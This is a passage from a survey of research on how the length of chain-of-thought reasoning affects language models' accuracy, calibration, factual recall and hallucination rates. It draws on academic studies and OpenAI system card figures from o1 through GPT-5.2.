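Accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, according to Hu and colleagues. They describe traces in which a model keeps elaborating a plan without acting on it, or discards a correct answer that the user supplied and starts over. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. These figures don't show that length causes errors, because a hard question can lead to both a long trace and a wrong answer. One possible cause of the fall in accuracy is that errors accumulate from step to step, as in long calculations. Guo and colleagues also cite evidence that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable.

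Stronger evidence comes from giving a model the same questions with different amounts of reasoning. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), using tasks designed to expose failures. In one problem, you have an apple and an orange, there is a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and the question is how many fruits you have. The answer is two, but Claude models increasingly tried to use the irrelevant probability as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's reasoning models were less distracted by such details, but were more easily misled when a simple question looked like a famous puzzle.

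In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With short reasoning they relied mostly on hours of study, which was sensible, and with longer reasoning they gave more weight to weaker clues such as sleep and stress. Adding examples with known grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, long traces tended to test too many possibilities and to doubt deductions that were already correct. Since the researchers looked for tasks where longer reasoning hurts, their results show that this can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use. (A later section covers longer reasoning on factual questions.)

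### Confidence and false alarms

Written steps can raise a model's accuracy and still make it less useful, if they make its mistakes harder to tell from its correct answers. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found this when they used models to detect unsafe content and hallucinations. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when the models were allowed almost no false alarms, they caught more cases with reasoning off.

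Such a detector gives every message a score, often the probability that the model assigns to the word "harmful" as its answer, and the operator flags messages above a chosen threshold. Suppose there are 100 harmful messages and 1,000 harmless ones, with these invented scores:

| Score | Off: harmful | Off: harmless | On: harmful | On: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 70 | 10 | 95 | 30 |
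| 0.5 to 0.9 | 18 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.5 | 12 | 940 | 5 | 970 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies 93.5% of messages correctly with reasoning off and 96.8% with reasoning on. Suppose the operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless messages, or ten in total. With reasoning off, a threshold of 0.9 meets this limit and catches 70 harmful messages. With reasoning on, 125 messages share the top score, say 0.99, and 30 of them are harmless, so no threshold can separate these from the 95 harmful ones. The operator could flag a random third of the 125, but this would catch only about 32 harmful messages.

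Extreme scores do damage when doubtful cases get the same score as clear ones, because the order between them is lost. Chain of thought makes this likely. Once the model has written that a message is harmful, it is almost certain to answer "harmful", however uncertain it was before it began. If 70% of its possible traces reach that conclusion, its overall probability is about 0.7, but any single trace produces a score near 0.99 or near 0.01. Averaging the scores from ten traces would recover much of the lost information, but would take ten times the computation. Chegini and colleagues found that simply combining the two modes kept the strengths of both, as one would expect if the scores with reasoning off can rank messages that reasoning leaves tied. They also found that the model's token probabilities worked much better than asking it to state its confidence.

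The same difficulty affects tools that look for hallucinations in a model's own answers. Many of them treat low token probabilities or unusual internal activity as warning signs. Jiahao Cheng and colleagues tested such tools in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025). Chain of thought reduced hallucinations but also weakened these signals, which made the remaining hallucinations harder to detect. A false answer can show as few warning signs as a true one when the steps before it support it.

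In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues asked models to state how sure they were and found a more favorable result. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning training in 33 of 36 model-dataset combinations. Their calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and it got worse when the researchers removed the parts where the model considered alternatives or backtracked. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on reasoning training.

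A well-calibrated model can still be a poor detector when false alarms must be rare. In the example above, 95 (76%) of the 125 messages with the top score are harmful. If the model assigned each of them a 76% probability of being harmful, it would be perfectly calibrated on that group, but the operator still couldn't tell which 30 were harmless.

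## Simple factual questions with reasoning off, on and lengthened

Some factual questions, such as who wrote a certain novel, require no calculation and, unlike two-hop questions, no intermediate fact. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) repeats a common view that simple factual retrieval often gains little or nothing from written reasoning steps.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning helps models recall such facts too. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. Each model had the same parameters in both modes and couldn't search the web, so any gain from reasoning had to come from better access to what the model had already stored.

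The questions came from two sets of 1,000. SimpleQA Verified is a corrected selection from SimpleQA, a collection of short, difficult questions written by people. One question asks what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. EntityQuestions consists of fixed templates filled in with names. The researchers used four templates, which ask for a product's maker, a musician's label, a book's author and a person's spouse. All four have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely.

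### Facts a model rarely produces without reasoning

The main measure was pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode. If *c* of *n* answers to a question are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen answers are wrong. If 2 of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is about 19% and pass@50 is about 75%. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

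Large values of *k* show whether reasoning helps a model recall additional facts or only makes answers it already gives more frequent. Suppose a model gives the right author in 30 of 100 answers without reasoning and in 60 with it. Pass@1 doubles, but pass@100 is 100% in both modes, so this kind of gain disappears as *k* grows. In all three models, on both datasets, the advantage of reasoning persisted as *k* grew, and often widened. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@*k* at some values of *k*. The models could therefore recall some facts with reasoning that they almost never produced without it.

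To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues combined the whole curve into one number:

Ω = Σ *k* · *g<sub>k</sub>* / Σ *k*,

where *g<sub>k</sub>* is the relative gain in pass@*k* from turning reasoning on, and the sums run from *k* = 1 to 100. Ω was larger for weaker models, which the researchers interpret as a sign that weaker models have more knowledge they can't reach directly. But a relative gain also looks larger when the starting score is low. A rise from 5% to 10% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%.

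The gains didn't depend on questions that needed several steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified are single-step, and reasoning didn't clearly help more on the questions labeled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. There were few questions with those labels, so a moderate difference is still possible.

If the models sometimes reasoned even with reasoning off, as many models did in Ariel and colleagues' tests, the benefit of reasoning may be larger than measured. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models do this more often on open-ended questions, like the ones here, than on yes-or-no questions.

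### Replacing the trace with "Let me think."

Gekhman and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gain in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced each of its reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, and had the model answer again. The filler contains no information about the question, yet single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

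On the question about Pennington, for example, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off. In its real trace, it only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't run, but it then gave the right year, 2018. It also answered 2018 after the repeated filler.

Some of this gain might come from the reasoning mode itself, if training had made the model better at answering in that mode. As a control, the researchers left the mode on and wrote "Let me think." only once. The model then answered the Pennington question incorrectly. On both datasets, writing the sentence once did consistently worse than repeating it, so the amount of filler matters as well as the mode.

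On SimpleQA Verified, pass@*k* tended to rise as filler lengthened the input to 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No amount of filler matched real reasoning over the full range of *k*.

Because the filler is fixed text, it only lets the network do more computation in parallel, as in the arithmetic tests with filler, although Gekhman and colleagues describe it as a way around the depth limit of a single forward pass.

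Earlier models couldn't use filler this way, as Wei and colleagues found with rows of dots. In 2023, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reported the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Tamera Lanham had already found no benefit in similar experiments with Claude. In 2024, *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, showed that transformers could learn to use filler. On certain tasks, their small networks did as well with dots as with a chain of thought, but only after special training on problems whose steps could run in parallel.

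Large models have since gained the ability without such training, as the two-hop tests with counting showed. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found it in open models too. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Adding 100 to 500 filler tokens between the question and the answer raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences scored about ten points lower. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had not yet seen the question.

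The benefit still varies between models. Brauer and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters gained a little on a task about the letters in place names and nothing on addition. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the best type and amount of filler differed among smaller models tested on multiple-choice questions. More than 64 padding tokens severely harmed the performance of all but one model.

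### Related facts as cues

The traces listed possible answers, proposed searches, or stated facts related to the question, and rarely contained a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that stating related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking of one concept can remind people of related ones. They call this effect factual priming.

To test it, they had another model extract the facts from each trace, leaving out any that repeated the question or revealed either the correct answer or the one Gemini 2.5 Flash had chosen. Gemini then answered again using the remaining facts. They put these facts in the prompt with reasoning off, or in place of its trace with reasoning on. For comparison, Gemini also answered with meaningless text of the same length.

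The facts helped considerably more than the meaningless text in both versions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning trace with a list of facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text.

In one example, researchers asked the model for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and correctly chose Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of its reasoning text with reasoning off, and it again answered Birendra. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. In this example, the list did more than make related facts easier to recall, because a model given the first nine kings in order only has to continue the sequence.

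A list can also help by mentioning the answer in passing. The researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so a possible answer could still appear in other facts. When they removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank, but the list still clearly outperformed meaningless text. Related facts therefore help even when they don't name the answer, though part of the original benefit came from seeing its name.

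In Gekhman and colleagues' single-answer results, repeating "Let me think." produced most of the gain that full reasoning did, which suggests that recalled facts contribute less than they conclude. Full reasoning raised the model's score by 7.3 points to 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and by 11.2 points to 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Repeating "Let me think." raised it by 5.6 and 9.7 points. The full-reasoning figures leave out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second, for which the model never produced a trace whose facts were all correct. These were probably hard questions, so the true gain from full reasoning may be slightly smaller.

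The researchers based their conclusion on pass@*k* over many samples, where filler fell further behind. Both results can be true if extra computation mostly makes fairly likely answers even more likely, while related facts make less likely answers easier to reach. Someone who asks a question once would then get most of the benefit from the extra computation, or from the reasoning mode itself.

### False facts in the trace

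A model that retrieves its own cues may retrieve false ones. To measure this, Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 traces per question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every extracted fact with a web search. They excluded traces without facts and traces with facts that the search couldn't confirm or refute, and called a trace clean if all its facts were correct.

| Share of traces that led to a correct answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
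|---|---|---|
| Clean traces | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| Traces with at least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The researchers checked 20 of the verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. However, they had told the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some of the facts marked incorrect may be true but obscure.

The gap in the table is also calculated across easy and hard questions together. A model that knows little about a minor composer will tend to state false facts about him and get his date of death wrong, even if the false facts don't affect the date it gives. The researchers therefore compared clean and flawed traces for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and excluded those where the answers were always right or always wrong.

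They plotted each question's accuracy after flawed traces against its accuracy after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which suggests that flawed traces lead to fewer correct answers even when the question is the same. But random variation in the scores for clean traces also flattens the line, and it can be considerable with as few as ten traces for a question, so the slopes may overstate the difference.

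Even a clear difference within questions wouldn't show that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because the researchers observed these facts and didn't insert them. If the model confuses a scientist with another of the same name, for example, that confusion could cause both the false facts in the trace and the wrong year at the end. A model may also settle on a wrong answer early and then invent facts that fit it. To test for causation, an experimenter could insert a false fact into a clean trace, let the model continue, and compare its answer with the one it gives when the inserted fact is true.

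False facts in a reasoning trace can still indicate that the answer is wrong. In a simulation, the researchers kept only traces that stated facts, which raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Keeping only traces whose facts were all correct raised it further, to 31.3% and 59.8%. In practice, this would require many traces and a web search for every fact, and a system that can search could look up the answer instead. The researchers suggest rewarding traces with correct facts during training.

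### Stored facts that a model can't recall

Reasoning can only help recall if models store facts that they can't produce directly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated how many such facts there are. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to each question. Two of the researchers also worked on *Thinking to Recall*, so the studies aren't fully independent, but their methods differ.

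To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers turned reasoning off and gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the word before the answer. In one version the model had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a question placed at the end. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time in either version. They counted it as known only if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two of the questions followed the order of the original text and two reversed it. For example, one direction asks where Oasis played its first gig, and the other asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

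By these definitions, the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when answering directly and 11% to 12% when reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but didn't know directly, and no more than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

The definitions widen the gap between storing and knowing, because a model needs only one success to count as storing a fact but four to count as knowing it. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four questions, it would know only 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%, of the facts. Results on questions about the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so the real effect is smaller. The Wikipedia passage might also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude answers that were easy to guess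 from the context.

Comparing common and rare facts gives evidence that depends less on the definitions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the common ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning added 11.3 points for the common facts and 20.1 for the rare ones. Reasoning also helped GPT-5 more on reverse questions (19 points) than on direct ones (12 points). With reasoning off, models were worse at reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list, so they had stored the connection but couldn't always retrieve it when asked in reverse.

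This may also explain why some tests find no benefit from reasoning on simple facts. If a test covers well-known facts that a model recalls directly, reasoning adds little.

Calderon and colleagues also found that models trained to reason were right more consistently with reasoning on when they answered the same question repeatedly. This is the opposite of what they would expect if reasoning worked by producing more varied guesses, which could raise pass@*k* without improving recall.

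Researchers outside Google have found similar gains. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, gave models a few retrieved facts that didn't include the answer. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 50.9% to 60.1%, and on two other sets of simple questions by about 3 points each. The older Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no reasoning mode, gained nothing on these sets from a prompt that asked it to reason step by step.

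Ying and colleagues also trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to write linking facts for a second copy, whose parameters they left unchanged. With these facts, the second copy scored 59.7% on TriviaQA. Because the researchers inserted the facts, this is better evidence of a causal effect than the comparison of clean and flawed traces. But the training rewarded any fact that led to a right answer, even one that contained the answer, so some of the gain may have come from facts of that kind.

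Reasoning models may not yet use their reasoning well to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that asking reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall but not their mathematics. This suggests that training on mathematics had already taught them to reason effectively in that subject, but not when retrieving facts. Training on TriviaQA questions raised accuracy on TriviaQA by 9.9%, but on SimpleQA by only 0.6%.

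### Longer reasoning and the willingness to answer

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested whether longer reasoning improves recall further, using 12 reasoning models, and 14 in a later version. They raised the effort setting or the token budget where a model had one. For Qwen3 and the small distilled DeepSeek models, they added "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning. The questions included 800 from SimpleQA and 824 from FRAMES, a set that often requires combining several facts. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know".

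Longer reasoning didn't consistently raise accuracy in most models. On FRAMES, GPT-5 mini and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b gained about 5 points when reasoning effort rose from low to medium. High effort tripled the number of reasoning tokens but brought no further gain. On SimpleQA, accuracy mostly stayed flat.

The hallucination rate, here the share of all questions answered wrongly, changed much more. On SimpleQA, it rose by about 25 points for gpt-oss-20b between low and high effort, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and by 12 for o3-mini. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

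Zhao and colleagues traced most of these changes to the models' willingness to answer. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort. In the models that improved, longer reasoning mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions. Grok-3 mini declined to answer 93.1% of the questions it no longer got wrong, and answered the rest correctly.

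These percentages are less striking than they look, because a small model gets few SimpleQA questions right. Suppose it answers 5 of 100 correctly, declines 60 and gets 35 wrong. Only the 65 questions it didn't get wrong can become new errors, and it declined 60 of those, or 92%. So a figure of about 95% is close to what we would expect if new errors were spread at random over those 65 questions. The totals are better evidence, because if wrong answers rise by 25 points and correct answers hardly change, abstentions must fall by almost as much.

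One pair of traces shows how longer reasoning can lead a model to answer when it would otherwise decline. The question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered a few years and declined to answer. At high effort, it first suggested 2008 and noted that it needed to confirm this, then tried 2005. It claimed to know that the association's 2005 list included him, although it had no access to any list, and finally wrote that it was "fairly sure" of an answer that was wrong.

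Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Here the model guessed first and then invented the evidence, which is one way that false facts and wrong answers can appear in the same trace. The researchers found such cases by reading individual traces, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

With a reasoning budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out before it finished reasoning and then declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it could finish, so it answered more questions. Of its new errors on SimpleQA, 76.5% were on questions it had previously declined. Its accuracy also rose with the budget, but only until the budget was large enough for it to finish reasoning.

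Unlike making one trace longer, generating several answers and taking a majority vote reduced wrong answers in all five models tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini with 15 samples. Most of the improvement again came from abstentions, and accuracy rarely increased much.

### Some reasoning compared with none

Zhao and colleagues also compared a small amount of reasoning with none. The table covers SimpleQA, and its last two columns give wrong answers as a share of the questions the model attempted.

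| Model | Correct, off | Correct, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on | Wrong if attempted, off | Wrong if attempted, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% | 85% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% | 62% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 95% | 90% |
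| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% | 92% | 91% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. (Its "off" setting was minimal effort, at which it used no reasoning tokens.) The two Qwen models declined more questions, so they gave far fewer wrong answers but no more correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 71% of the questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off, and about the same share of its answers were wrong in both modes. Claude Sonnet 4 also attempted more questions with reasoning on, but its prompts differed between the two modes, so its results are weaker evidence of reasoning's effect.

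On FRAMES, where many questions combine several facts, reasoning raised accuracy in all six models. GPT-5 improved from 14.6% to 64.9%, partly because it had declined to answer 75% of the questions at minimal effort.

A rise in accuracy can therefore reflect better recall, more attempts or both. This makes the single-answer gains in *Thinking to Recall* harder to interpret, because those results don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Calderon and colleagues graded models only on responses that were clearly right or wrong, and less than 5% of responses were neither, so the improvement in recall they found can't be mainly due to models attempting more questions.

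### What extra computation can't supply

Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on what reasoning can do without new information. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question *c*, let *M* be the trained model, and let *R* be the answer that it gives after any amount of reasoning or sampling. Everything in *R* comes from the question and the model, so

*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M* | *c*),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning can make better use of what the model has stored about the answer but can't add to it. If there are *m* equally likely answers, the chance of failing to give the right one is at least

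1 − (*I*(*A*; *M* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*.

If a question has 1,000 possible answers and a model has stored no information about which is correct, it will fail at least 90% of the time, however long it reasons. Three bits of information, enough to narrow the options to about 125, lower the minimum failure rate to about 60%.

The bound counts abstentions as failures, so it doesn't predict whether a model will hallucinate or decline to answer. It also matters little for facts the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they tested, so reasoning has considerable room to help. Together, the results fit a pattern in which a short trace recovers many of the stored facts that are hard to reach, and a longer one mostly adds attempts at facts the model lacks.

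An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of web-style research questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

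### Longer reasoning in newer models

The later version of Zhao and colleagues' study added GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with experiments running until March 2026. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's combined score for accuracy and reliability stayed at about 52% even with ten times as many reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score improved with longer reasoning, but the smallest token budgets had often cut its reasoning short.

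Models from late 2026 also gain little from the highest reasoning settings. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, created AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its index rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives zero for abstentions. In the company's results, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on this index at high effort and 43 one setting above. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly at maximum effort and 66% one setting below. These comparisons cover only the top of the range, so they don't show what the models gain between low and medium effort.

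Other recent tests vary the amount of reasoning on tasks that don't depend on recalling real facts. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on questions about small artificial worlds. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% with reasoning off to 8.1% at maximum effort, and its rate on questions about cause and effect rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. In *MemoReason* (2026), where models answer from a supplied text, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on texts about real facts rose from 90.8% at low effort to 94.3% at medium, then fell to 92.7% at high.

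*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist, so a model can avoid hallucinating only by recognizing that they don't exist or declining to answer. gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less on these questions at medium reasoning effort than at low, although longer reasoning had made it guess more often on SimpleQA. But at medium and high effort, many of its reasoning traces exceeded the token limit before it finished, so the lower rate may be partly due to missing answers.

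## Hallucination rates of commercial models, from OpenAI's o3 to late 2026

Longer reasoning can make a finished model guess more often, but that doesn't show how reasoning training affects a model. That question got wide press attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), a safety report, the company reported that both models gave more wrong answers to questions about people than its earlier reasoning model, o1.

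### From o1 to o3

OpenAI used two sets of factual questions: SimpleQA and its own PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people.

| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA | Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | Correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |
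| SimpleQA | Neither | 9% | 0% | 1% |

The "neither" rows are 100% minus the correct and wrong answers. OpenAI doesn't state what its hallucination rate is a percentage of, but o1's correct and wrong answers on PersonQA add up to only 63%, so the total must include questions that o1 declined.

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models contain less knowledge about the world. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, which leads to more correct claims and more false ones. The company added that finding the cause would take more research.

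The figures fit this explanation. Out of every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o1 had guessed on 29 of the questions it declined and got 12 right, it would have matched o3's scores. The test therefore can't show whether o3 knew more about people or only guessed more. Wrong answers also rose from 25% to 36% of attempted questions, as expected if o3 answered questions that a more cautious model would have declined.

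Since o1 and o3 are both reasoning models, comparing them can't show the effect of reasoning training itself. At most, it could show the effect of more such training or a different kind, and OpenAI describes their training only in general terms.

Hallucination rates also vary among models without reasoning training. According to the news story *OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), OpenAI had earlier reported PersonQA hallucination rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o hallucinated almost as often as o3, while o1, a reasoning model, had the lowest rate of all.

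The essay *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* argues that reasoning is probably not to blame for the rise in hallucination, because GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. GPT-4.5, however, both declined less and hallucinated less, so the essay proposes that the cause may be a training step that OpenAI applied to GPT-4o and the newer reasoning models but not to GPT-4.5. It also cites an independent test in which the latest Claude and Gemini models declined more often than almost all of OpenAI's models.

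This is a good argument against treating reasoning training as the only possible cause. But GPT-4o and o3 could have learned to guess in different ways. o3's training may have included outcome rewards, which favor guessing.

PersonQA is also weak evidence for a general claim. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. Results were different on tests of faithfulness to a source. When models summarized about 1,000 documents, o3-mini at high reasoning effort hallucinated in 0.8% of its summaries, compared with 1.2% for GPT-4.5 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. These differences amount to only a few summaries and may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that reasoning made summaries worse.

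### GPT-5 and the end of the rise

In OpenAI's own tests, the rise didn't last. One of the company's aims in training GPT-5, released in August 2025, was to reduce hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and the faster gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. Its section on hallucinations has no results for PersonQA, the test that caused the alarm. It does include results for SimpleQA, for long answers on general topics, and for biographies of notable people, the closest of the three to PersonQA in subject.

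The table combines the card's SimpleQA results with three of OpenAI's charts: *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The SimpleQA figures are shares of all questions, and the others are shares of the factual claims in the models' responses.

| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | Biographies without search, wrong claims | Biographies with search, wrong claims | ChatGPT prompts with search, wrong claims |
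|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 5.6% | – | 12.9% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 6.9% | – | 9.6% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 24.2% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 37.7% | 5.1% | – |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 3.7% | 1.0% | – |

The two small reasoning models show most clearly that a model can hallucinate less without knowing more. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, but it answered only 26% of questions wrongly, compared with 75% for o4-mini. It declined about half of the questions, while o4-mini declined almost none. When it did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini, so it was fairly good at choosing which questions to decline.

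The change from o3 to gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA was much smaller. OpenAI's figures for o3 had moved by five points since April, from 49% correct and 51% wrong to 54% correct and 46% wrong. The company tests the latest version of each model and warns that results may differ from those published at launch. A gap of a few points between two system cards is therefore weak evidence of progress.

The biography results weaken the argument based on GPT-4o. Without search, 24.2% of o3's claims about people were wrong, more than four times the 5.6% for GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, though the two were wrong about equally often on short questions and ordinary ChatGPT prompts. But gpt-5-thinking was more accurate than GPT-4o on biographies, which suggests that the problem was specific to o3 and o4-mini rather than common to reasoning models.

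To get these rates, OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each response and check them in groups of ten with web search. The rate per claim depends on which facts a model includes. If one model gives only a politician's best-known offices and another adds schools, dates and relatives, the second will probably make more errors per claim even if both are equally accurate on the same facts. The biography chart doesn't show how many claims each model made, so some of o3's errors may have come from including more detail.

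For the ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI counted an average of 7.2 correct claims per response from gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 from o3, so gpt-5-thinking's lower error rate didn't come from giving much less information. The share of responses with at least one major error fell from 22.0% for o3 to 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. A language model with web access graded the responses. Human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims, and OpenAI found that when they disagreed, the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed.

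Search cut o3's errors in biographies from 24.2% to 5.7%, and o4-mini's from 37.7% to 5.1%. But gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without search than either of these older reasoning models made with it. Human Progress quotes a researcher, Asai, who found that GPT-5 without internet access invented or garbled half as many citations of academic papers as GPT-4o, but still got 39% of them wrong.

The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, made fewer than half as many wrong claims as gpt-5-main on ChatGPT prompts, but gpt-5-main was slightly better on long answers about general concepts without search, with 0.8% of claims wrong compared with 1.1%. OpenAI describes the two as separate models, so they may differ in more than reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA test is a cleaner comparison because it used the same model at different settings. In that test, reasoning reduced GPT-5's wrong answers.

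### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

Later models continued to improve, though not at every step. Aigazine, reporting on OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, gives these figures for prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and GPT-5.2 was better than both. The rates for GPT-5 differ from those in its own card, where 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of responses had a major error. One measure went down and the other went up, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the model version, and only rates from the same card can be safely compared.

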